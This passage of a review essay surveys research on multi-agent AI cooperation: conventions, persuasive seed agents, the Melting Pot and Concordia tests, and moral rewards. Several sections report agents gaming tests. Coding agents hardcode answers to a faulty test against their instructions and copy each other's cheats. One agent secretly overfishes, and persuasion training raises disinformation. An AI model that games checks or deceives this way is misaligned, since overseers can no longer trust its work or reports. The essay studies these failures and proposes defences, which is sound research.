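The researchers then made a harmless colour taboo as well. Agents with both taboos learned to avoid the poisonous berry better than agents with only the useful one, even though the extra taboo meant giving up good food or losing points for eating it. Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between enforcing and obeying. An enforcer has to spot a marked agent, chase it and aim, whatever the taboo, but agents must learn separately which berry each taboo forbids. With two taboos, more agents are marked early in training, so everyone gets more practice at enforcement. Punishment then becomes quicker and more certain, which makes it easier to learn what to avoid.

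To check this, the researchers put frozen copies of the agents alone in a room with a single berry or a marked player. Copies from groups with the silly rule zapped the marked player sooner and avoided the poison more. Among the 15 populations that had only the useful taboo, those that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). An earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports that some of these populations went back to zapping innocent agents, while those with the silly rule did not.

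The silly rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, so the result doesn't justify filling a system with arbitrary rules. A developer might give agents the same practice more efficiently, for instance by marking some of them at random early on. The researchers also chose both taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them, so the experiment tests how agents learn to live under norms, not how norms arise.

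The result about the useful taboo may be the more important one for training assistants. A colleague who objects immediately gives a learning signal much earlier than a project's final result does. But that signal is only as good as the rule behind it, and the agents also learned to avoid the harmless berry.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can reach agreement without additional training. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes its last five games but does not mention that the agent belongs to a larger population.

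With each of the four models tested, all the agents came to use the same letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the models. This is a convention, because no agent would gain by choosing a different letter from its partner. Only the agents' contexts had changed, so clearing their memories would have erased the convention.

Some letters became the norm far more often than others, even when a single agent showed no preference. With just two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. They almost always repeated a letter that had just worked and switched after one failure. After playing M and then Q without a match either time, they went back to M 84.8% of the time, but after playing Q and then M without a match, they went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. An unbiased agent would have gone back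 to its first letter equally often in both cases. The difference then grew across the population because agents met M more often and were more likely to succeed with it.

A test of one agent with an empty memory would miss this bias. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing with more sensitive words. Single agents from four models had nearly identical leanings between "her" and "his", but in groups, two of the models settled on "her" and the other two on "his". Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a size that ranged from two agents to about 10,000, a population that agreed at all always agreed on the same word.

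Those large populations did not have a norm by Anagnou and Salge's third test, because they could never have settled on an alternative. Their agreement reflected a bias that the copies shared but that appeared only when they interacted. A developer who mistook this agreement for the considered view of thousands of agents and trained on it would reinforce a quirk of one model.

Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Groups of Llama 3.1 dropped the weaker letter without any added agents.

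Agents in larger groups don't seem to be less swayed by the majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly the majority's opinion influenced each agent in groups of 20 to 500. The influence stayed about the same or grew slightly in larger groups.

### A trained agent among untrained teammates

A small minority might also spread cooperation. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a "seed" agent to spread it by arguing for it. They used the Red-Black Game, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each round, team members speak in turn and then vote on whether to play Black (cooperate) or Red (defect). If both teams cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The stakes are three times as high in round 5, five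 times in round 8 and ten times in round 10.

They made the seed as follows:

1. They compared seven models and chose Kimi-K2, which cooperated most, as the teacher. Qwen3-14B, which cooperated least, became the student.
2. They simulated 10,000 games, set in stories about matters such as climate policy and vaccine sharing, against opponents that ranged from always cooperating to always defecting.
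3. Kimi-K2 wrote model speeches for these games. Its instructions were to answer earlier speakers, argue from everyone's welfare and keep cooperating even after the other team had exploited it.
4. A filter kept examples in which the agent cooperated on principle, whatever the opponent had done. It removed those that argued for retaliation or looked only at outcomes.
5. Qwen3-14B learned to imitate what was left.

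The researchers then placed seeds among ordinary copies of Qwen3-14B, in stories that were not in the training data. Without a seed, teams cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. One seed among five raised this to 62.2%, and a team of only seeds cooperated 95.6% of the time. The ordinary copies' parameters never changed, so the seed could influence them only through their context.

Results varied a good deal around this average. In a later set of runs, one seed in a team of five raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a story about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war. Adding one model fine-tuned on general reasoning to a team also raised the rate to 41%, though adding more did not raise it further. Some of the effect may therefore come from having any different model on the team. The seed also did no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro with a prompt telling it to cooperate,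 so special training isn't the only way to get a persuasive teammate.

To test whether the arguments mattered, the researchers muted the seeds, letting them vote but not explain their votes. With one muted seed, cooperation fell to 38%. Hsing and colleagues conclude that persuasion drives the effect, but their results with three or four muted seeds are puzzling. Cooperation was 50% and the two teams' combined score was zero. Three votes are a majority of five, so a team whose seeds all voted to cooperate would have cooperated in every round. Averaging a team that always cooperates with an opponent that always defects would produce both figures. If the muted figures cover both teams and the unmuted figures cover only one, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the arguments.

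In another test, the researchers waited until teams were cooperating steadily and then replaced the seeds with ordinary copies. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that started with one seed, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that started with three. Cooperation lasted best in stories with an obvious moral, such as the pandemic, and worst in a version with only abstract payoffs. The new agents could still see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have just continued a pattern. No agent punished a teammate for voting to defect, so the cooperation was more a persistent habit than an enforced norm.

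### From team votes to trading

Hsing and colleagues also put the seed model into Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents on a grid need both sugar and spice to survive. Most produce too little of one, so they have to trade, and either side can break a deal. All the agents were prompted to exploit others. When all 100 ran the seed model, 91.5% of their dealings ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6% for 100 ordinary copies. They also survived to old age more often (85% against 13%).

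This is impressive transfer from a game with votes to one with private bargaining. But every agent in the better group had received the training, so the result doesn't show whether cooperation spreads. A separate test mixed trained altruists with ordinary, neutral agents. Neutral agents completed 34.8% of trades with each other when there were no altruists and 38.2% when altruists made up half the population. With smaller shares of altruists, they did no better than with none. The half-altruist population did show a clear rise late in the simulation. The overall effect may have been limited because a good trade reaches only one partner, who may already have met several cheats, whereas a speech reaches the whole team at once.

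### Cooperating with a team that always defects

The filter in step 4 removed retaliation, which stops a selfish partner from profiting in most opponent-shaping research. Hsing and colleagues also gave training examples a higher "robustness" score for cooperating after the other team had defected. Robustness to exploitation, as Piche and colleagues tested it, requires nearly the opposite behavior.

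Hsing and colleagues write that their main experiments used an opponent that always defects. The multipliers make the ten rounds worth as much as 25 ordinary ones, so a team facing this opponent would get:

| | Seeded team | Opponent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in every round | −75 | −75 | −150 |
| Cooperates in every round | −150 | +150 | 0 |

Cooperation raises the combined score, which the researchers wanted to maximise, but it doubles the team's own losses and rewards the opponent for defecting. A seed agent that persuades its teammates to accept this trade-off may be admirable in a vaccine programme, but the same behaviour would be a liability in an assistant that bargains for a family.

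Generous agents can also fail to protect what they share. In a fishery game in *Social Priors* (2026), four ordinary agents fished alongside one trained on antisocial text, and none of 15 such groups lasted 12 months. In one game, 70 tons of fish were left after the first month, and the group agreed on a limit of 15 tons each. The fifth agent asked for 25 tons anyway, privately planning to hide its aim, and the lake was empty a month later. It would have been emptied even if all five agents had kept to the limit, so the group needed a lower limit as well as a way to enforce it.

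The same persuasion can spread defection. When Hsing and colleagues trained a seed agent to argue for defecting and put it among Llama agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Agents can behave badly even when no one persuades them to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it played. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the answer the faulty test expected, which its instructions forbade.

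In most of the experiments, teammates could read each other's earlier code in a shared file. Software marked each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
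|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |

Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. Agents often gave acceptance as their reason for cheating, and 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after merely being told that programs which pass the visible tests are accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and weren't told this. But permission can't explain why a third of agents copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. The cheat also showed them how to pass a test that every honest attempt had failed. Vaid's results fit a mixture of the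 two explanations, with agents copying cheats both because they seem permitted and because they work.

Vaid planted one cheat in each network of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

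The cheating in the networks was imitation, since no label or teammate rewarded it. In the labelled teams it was closer to an enforced norm, though the enforcement came from a faulty test that passed cheats and failed honest programs. No model's parameters changed in either case, and the effect depended on what stayed in the context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

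*The Memory Trap* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8's own notes from ordinary, well-meaning interactions raised its rate of cheating on similar programming tasks from 29% to 74%. Claude Fable 5 was barely affected.

### Training on the groups' own records

When a developer trains a model on what its agents did in groups, a temporary pattern becomes a lasting one. Keeping only successful work as a precaution makes this worse when a problem has a faulty test, because every correct program fails and the only programs accepted are those that cheat.

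Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 problems, 20 of which have a faulty test, and solve 800 of the others properly. If the agents work alone and cheat at the 7% rate, about one cheat gets into the training data. If they have all seen an accepted cheat and copy it 94% of the time, about 19 cheats get in. Those 19 are only about 2% of the training examples, but they are nearly all of the examples of what to do when a test is wrong.

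Vaid leaves open whether training on accepted cheats does lasting damage, but other work suggests that it could. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that when one agent learns to cheat through reinforcement learning, the cheating can spread to agents whose parameters have not changed, and sometimes persists after the first agent has left. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested whether misbehavior can pass from text into a model's parameters, and found that fine-tuning ordinary copies of GPT-4.1 on a misaligned version's descriptions of itself made the copies misbehave too. A filter that checked only for cheating in code would not have removed those descriptions.

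Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach a team before acceptance does. Both would also produce better training data. Labels might help further, as they did when Yu and colleagues marked which moves came from an expert. But Vaid's agents copied many cheats despite a "rejected" label, so removing known cheats from the shared file seems safer. Developers should also keep some of the work that failed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. A developer who kept only accepted programs would discard all 84 reports.

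## Whether learned cooperation carries over to new partners and settings

A model trained on one group's records will later work with other agents on other tasks. If it still cooperates there without further training, researchers call this zero-shot transfer. The term covers both small and large changes in partners and settings. Cooperating with a stranger in a familiar game demonstrates much less transfer than cooperating in a real office.

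### Four distances

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves labelled A and B, until it cooperates reliably with copies of itself. The developer could then test it at four distances from its training:

1. New partners in the same game: the assistant plays with another company's agent, or with a person.
2. A new story over the same payoffs: the numbers stay the same, but the moves are now to share a vaccine or withhold it.
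3. A new game: the payoffs change, so cooperating may mean something else, such as one member of a group volunteering for an unpleasant job.
4. Real work with people: nobody states the payoffs or mentions a game, and the assistant has to notice for itself that two people's interests conflict.

Success at one distance from training doesn't guarantee success at the next, because each change removes something the assistant may have relied on. An assistant that responds well to any partner may have learned that the move labelled A is the good one, which won't help when the moves are renamed. One that recognises the dilemma in any story may have learned to do its share every time, which wastes effort when one volunteer is enough. An assistant that can find the cooperative move in a table of payoffs has had no practice at working out for itself what people stand to gain or lose.

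The story used to frame a game can matter a good deal. Even with the same payoffs, the seed agents that Hsing and colleagues trained had much more effect in some stories than in others. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) added moral stories to social dilemmas, so that the selfish move also broke an ethical norm. Models did not consistently choose the ethical move, and more capable models were not generally better at this.

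The prisoner's dilemma is a weak test of transfer because models have read so much about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, note that strategies such as tit-for-tat are common in training data. They showed models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. This suggests that a strong model depends little on recognising a strategy's name, although it may still recognise the logic.

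### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, which researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain released in 2021, tests how agents behave with strangers. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. It doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and they have to drive well either way. The test works as follows:

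1. The substrate is a game world without its players, meaning the map, the objects and the rules. In Clean Up, for example, agents earn points by picking berries, which grow poorly unless somebody cleans a river.
2. Researchers train the agents they want to test, called the focal population, in the substrate for as long as they like.
3. The designers of the test separately train a background population of other agents, often with special rewards that produce a particular behaviour. One Clean Up agent cleans only when others are cleaning. The focal agents never meet these agents during training.
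4. A scenario puts both populations into the substrate. In some scenarios the focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. In others they are the minority and have to fit in. A further kind fills every place with copies of a single focal agent.
5. The score is based on the focal agents' average points, R, and leaves out the background agents' points.

To make scenarios comparable, the researchers rescale the average so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1:

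score = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

If the focal agents average 100 points, the worst agent 20 and the best 180, the score is 80/160, or 0.5.

Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on 21 games. They also trained versions that shared rewards equally, except in zero-sum games. The versions that shared rewards generally did worse with strangers, meaning agents they hadn't trained with. In a game based on the stag hunt, where cooperating is risky unless others cooperate too, two kinds of agent scored about the same with their training partners whether or not they shared rewards. With strangers, the versions that shared rewards scored much closer to random play than those that didn't. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Piche and colleagues later found the same problem with language models.

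Clean Up was an exception, since only agents with shared rewards learned to play it much better than random. Background agents also earned more, on average, when playing with agents that had shared rewards. The main score doesn't reflect this benefit because it leaves out the background agents' points.

In a game about chemical reactions, one kind of agent did well with its training partners and with strangers but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Some agents had learned a specialised job and relied on others to do the rest. A company that plans to deploy thousands of copies of one assistant would need to check for this weakness.

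### A contest won by hand-written rules

In 2023 the researchers turned Melting Pot into a contest. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that it attracted more than 600 people. Teams prepared agents for four substrates with 7 to 16 players each, and 23 teams reached the final evaluation on 51 scenarios whose details they had not seen. Eight teams beat the best agent from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an updated version of the test.

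The winning team wrote separate rules for each substrate instead of training its agents. The rules included code to tell the team's own agents from strangers. The background agents often did badly when they played with high-scoring teams, especially those that used hand-written rules. In a video from a game about territory, two focal agents killed the only stranger and then shared the land.

Agents could therefore score well on a test of cooperation with strangers by working together against them. Leibo and colleagues had already suggested measuring the background agents' points separately, and after the contest the organisers concluded that several measures of social welfare would have been better than one. Developers could have the same problem with a team of assistants if they reward the team only for its own members' results.

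The 51 scenarios were also not entirely new to the teams. Twelve came from a practice phase in which teams could see their scores and adjust their agents, and the organisers suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than intended. The two top teams did very well on a few substrates and badly on others, so their high rank did not show a general ability to cooperate.

### Concordia and agents that talk

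The next contest, held for the NeurIPS 2024 conference, tested language models instead. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a simulated world in which agents state in ordinary language what they want to do, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens.

The contest used five basic situations. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over prices, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played small games such as the prisoner's dilemma. For the final evaluation, the organisers changed the time and place of the stories, the number of players and the other characters. The contest therefore combined new partners with new stories while keeping the same five underlying games.

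It attracted 197 people, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters. The teams wrote the software around the model, such as code to manage its memory or do calculations, but did not train the model itself. The results are therefore about how well people can design a cooperative agent for situations they haven't seen, and only indirectly about training.

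Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents' expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the rational agent in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

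Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development, which suggests that they had tailored the agents too closely to the practice scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes failed to write anything relevant. It was a small model even in 2024, so the average score is a poor guide to what current models can do. However, newer models still have trouble with changing partners. Tewolde and colleagues found that when models achieved cooperation through repeated play, it deteriorated drastically once their co-players varied.

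### Many kitchens or many partners

Researchers who want an agent to work with strangers usually train it with a variety of partners, as Strouse and colleagues did in *Overcooked*. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, instead kept the partner the same and varied the kitchen. If S(partner, agent, kitchen) is the score that a pair earns in a kitchen, the two approaches maximise different averages:

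- Many partners: the average of S(partner, agent, kitchen) over many partners in one kitchen
- Many kitchens: the average of S(agent, agent, kitchen) over many kitchens, always with a copy as the partner

The researchers wrote a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ different workable kitchens. They trained every agent for three billion steps, then paired agents from separate training runs. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero. These included agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, and with E3T, a newer method that makes the training partner partly random. Agents trained across many kitchens could work in the new ones.

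As expected, training in many kitchens helps agents in new kitchens. It also helped them work with unfamiliar partners in five standard kitchens, where they did better on average than agents trained in a single kitchen, even though only the single-kitchen agents had trained there.

Jha and colleagues explain that an agent trained in one kitchen can learn a fixed sequence of moves, such as going to the third cell from the left and picking something up. The sequence fails if a partner is standing in that cell. No fixed sequence works in every kitchen, so an agent trained in many kitchens has to learn what the job requires and, apparently, how to keep out of its partner's way.

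Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the hardest standard kitchens. The agents trained across kitchens scored higher than those trained with Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in those two kitchens. People still rated the agents trained across kitchens as better partners than the E3T agents, and bumped into them less often. The researchers suggest that these agents adapted to people even when the people had a poor plan, which may have lowered the pair's score.

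Extra training in one standard kitchen made the agents better at working with new partners in that kitchen but worse in new kitchens. A company that adapts a general assistant to one team's habits might see a similar trade-off.

The comparison is limited because every kitchen involved the same kind of cooking, so a new kitchen was a smaller change than a new game. The two cooks also shared the score in every kitchen, so neither could gain by defecting. When interests conflict, varied tasks may not be enough, since the small networks that Weis and colleagues trained needed a mixture of partners to learn to cooperate. Jha and colleagues leave combining their method with others for later work, and training in many kitchens with many partners seems the obvious next experiment.

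### Learning to win over an audience

Bad habits that models learn with simulated partners can also carry over to real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models of about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two versions of each message, and the model learned to imitate the winning version. In a second training method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

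The researchers then compared each model before and after training, using new products, candidates and stories. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the results El and Zou emphasise. A gain of 6.3% means the audience preferred the trained model's message 56.3% of the time.

| | Gain | Relative rise in harmful content | Share of messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
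| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | 2.28% and 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation | 5.70% and 6.97% |
| Elections | 4.9% | 12.5% more populist rhetoric | 26.69% and 30.01% |
| Social media | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation | 1.66% and 4.79% |
| Social media | 7.5% | 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.60% and 1.86% |

These increases are worrying because the models had instructions to stay truthful, but they are not equally well supported. The rise in disinformation on social media is large and appeared in all three of GPT-4o's checks. The rise in deceptive marketing appeared in only one. In the other two, GPT-4o flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training.

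Some of the pairings are also misleading. The 4.9% gain in elections came from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populism reported beside it came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4% with the same training. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies. Deceptive marketing and populism still rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Training models to win an audience therefore often makes them less honest, though how much depends on the model and the audience.

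The persuasion clearly carried over to people. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had. El and Zou note that real users, unlike a simulated audience, can draw on outside knowledge and so might penalise false claims. They did not test whether the models became more deceptive at other tasks. He and colleagues provide better evidence of deception carrying over, since models trained on hidden-role games became more evasive in a separate test of honesty.

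### Moral rewards

If rewarding models for winning can teach them to deceive, a developer might reward moral conduct directly. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat or another learning model. The prompt showed the payoffs and the players' previous moves, but it didn't name the game and labeled the moves "action1" and "action2".

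The researchers compared four main rewards. One was the model's own points. Another was a penalty, ξ, for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, based on the idea in deontological ethics that actions should follow moral rules. A third was the two players' combined points, which is closer to utilitarianism. The last was the model's own points minus the penalty. In a round after the partner has cooperated, the rewards are:

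| Model's move, partner's move | Own points | Rule only | Combined points | Own points and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −ξ | 4 | 4 − ξ |
| Defect, defect | 1 | −ξ | 2 | 1 − ξ |

With combined points, cooperating gives a higher reward in that round whatever the partner does, even after the partner has defected. The reward therefore encourages the model to cooperate even with a partner that exploits it. The rule alone favors neither move after a defection.

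The reward that combines an agent's own points with the rule comes closest to tit-for-tat. If the partner has just cooperated, cooperating gives the higher reward in that round as long as the penalty ξ is above 1. If the partner has just defected, the penalty doesn't apply, and defecting earns 1 more point than cooperating. A developer could therefore get something like reciprocity without opponent shaping, but only by deciding in advance what counts as a violation, which is easy in a game with two moves and much harder in a conversation.

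Training with moral rewards also led a model to abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several other games defined by a table of payoffs. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar, and the training too long, for the result to show much about generalisation. The objection is fair because changing the payoff table and keeping a similar prompt is about the smallest change that makes a new game.

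*Pedagogical Games* describes later work that tested a much larger change. The researchers used moral rewards to train models on games that contained only numbers and no moral language. Harmful actions fell by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, not after games of reciprocity between pairs. The games also had to be about as complex as the model could handle.

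This is some of the most direct evidence that training with groups can teach something that training in pairs does not, but it doesn't show that the number of players was the reason. In a public goods game, a player can't easily reward or punish a particular member, so the model may have learned to consider everyone's welfare instead of keeping track of what each partner deserves. Training on public goods games with two players and with five would help separate the two explanations.

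### Studies by distance

The table lists the main studies by the farthest distance at which each one tested its agents.

| Distance | Study | Trained on | Tested on | Carried over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weis and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, mixed partners | Same game, similar partners | Not tested |
| New partners | Piche and colleagues | Bargaining with copies | Greedy and learning opponents | Mostly |
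| New partners | Strouse and colleagues | *Overcooked*, varied partners | People | Yes |
| New partners | Liao and colleagues | Negotiation with copies | People | Partly |
| New partners | Leibo and colleagues | Melting Pot substrates | Unfamiliar agents | Partly |
| New partners | Trivedi and colleagues | Four Melting Pot substrates | Unfamiliar agents | Partly |
| New partners | El and Zou | Simulated customers | People | Yes, for persuasion |
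| New partners and layouts | Jha and colleagues | Many kitchens, one partner | New kitchens, people | Yes |
| New partners and stories | Smith and colleagues | No training, only software design | New Concordia scenarios | Weakly |
| New game | He and colleagues | Hidden-role games | Other hidden-role games | Slightly |
| New game | Hsing and colleagues | Team votes | Trading simulation | Yes |
| New game | Tennant and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | Other payoff tables | Partly |
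| New game | *Pedagogical Games* | Public goods games | Unrelated environments | Yes |
| New task, no group | Kutasov and colleagues | Ethical advice | Agent's own dilemmas | Yes |
| Real work with people | Tessler and colleagues | People's rankings of statements | New groups, citizens' assembly | Yes |
| Real work with people | humans& | Simulated projects | Simulated projects | Not shown |
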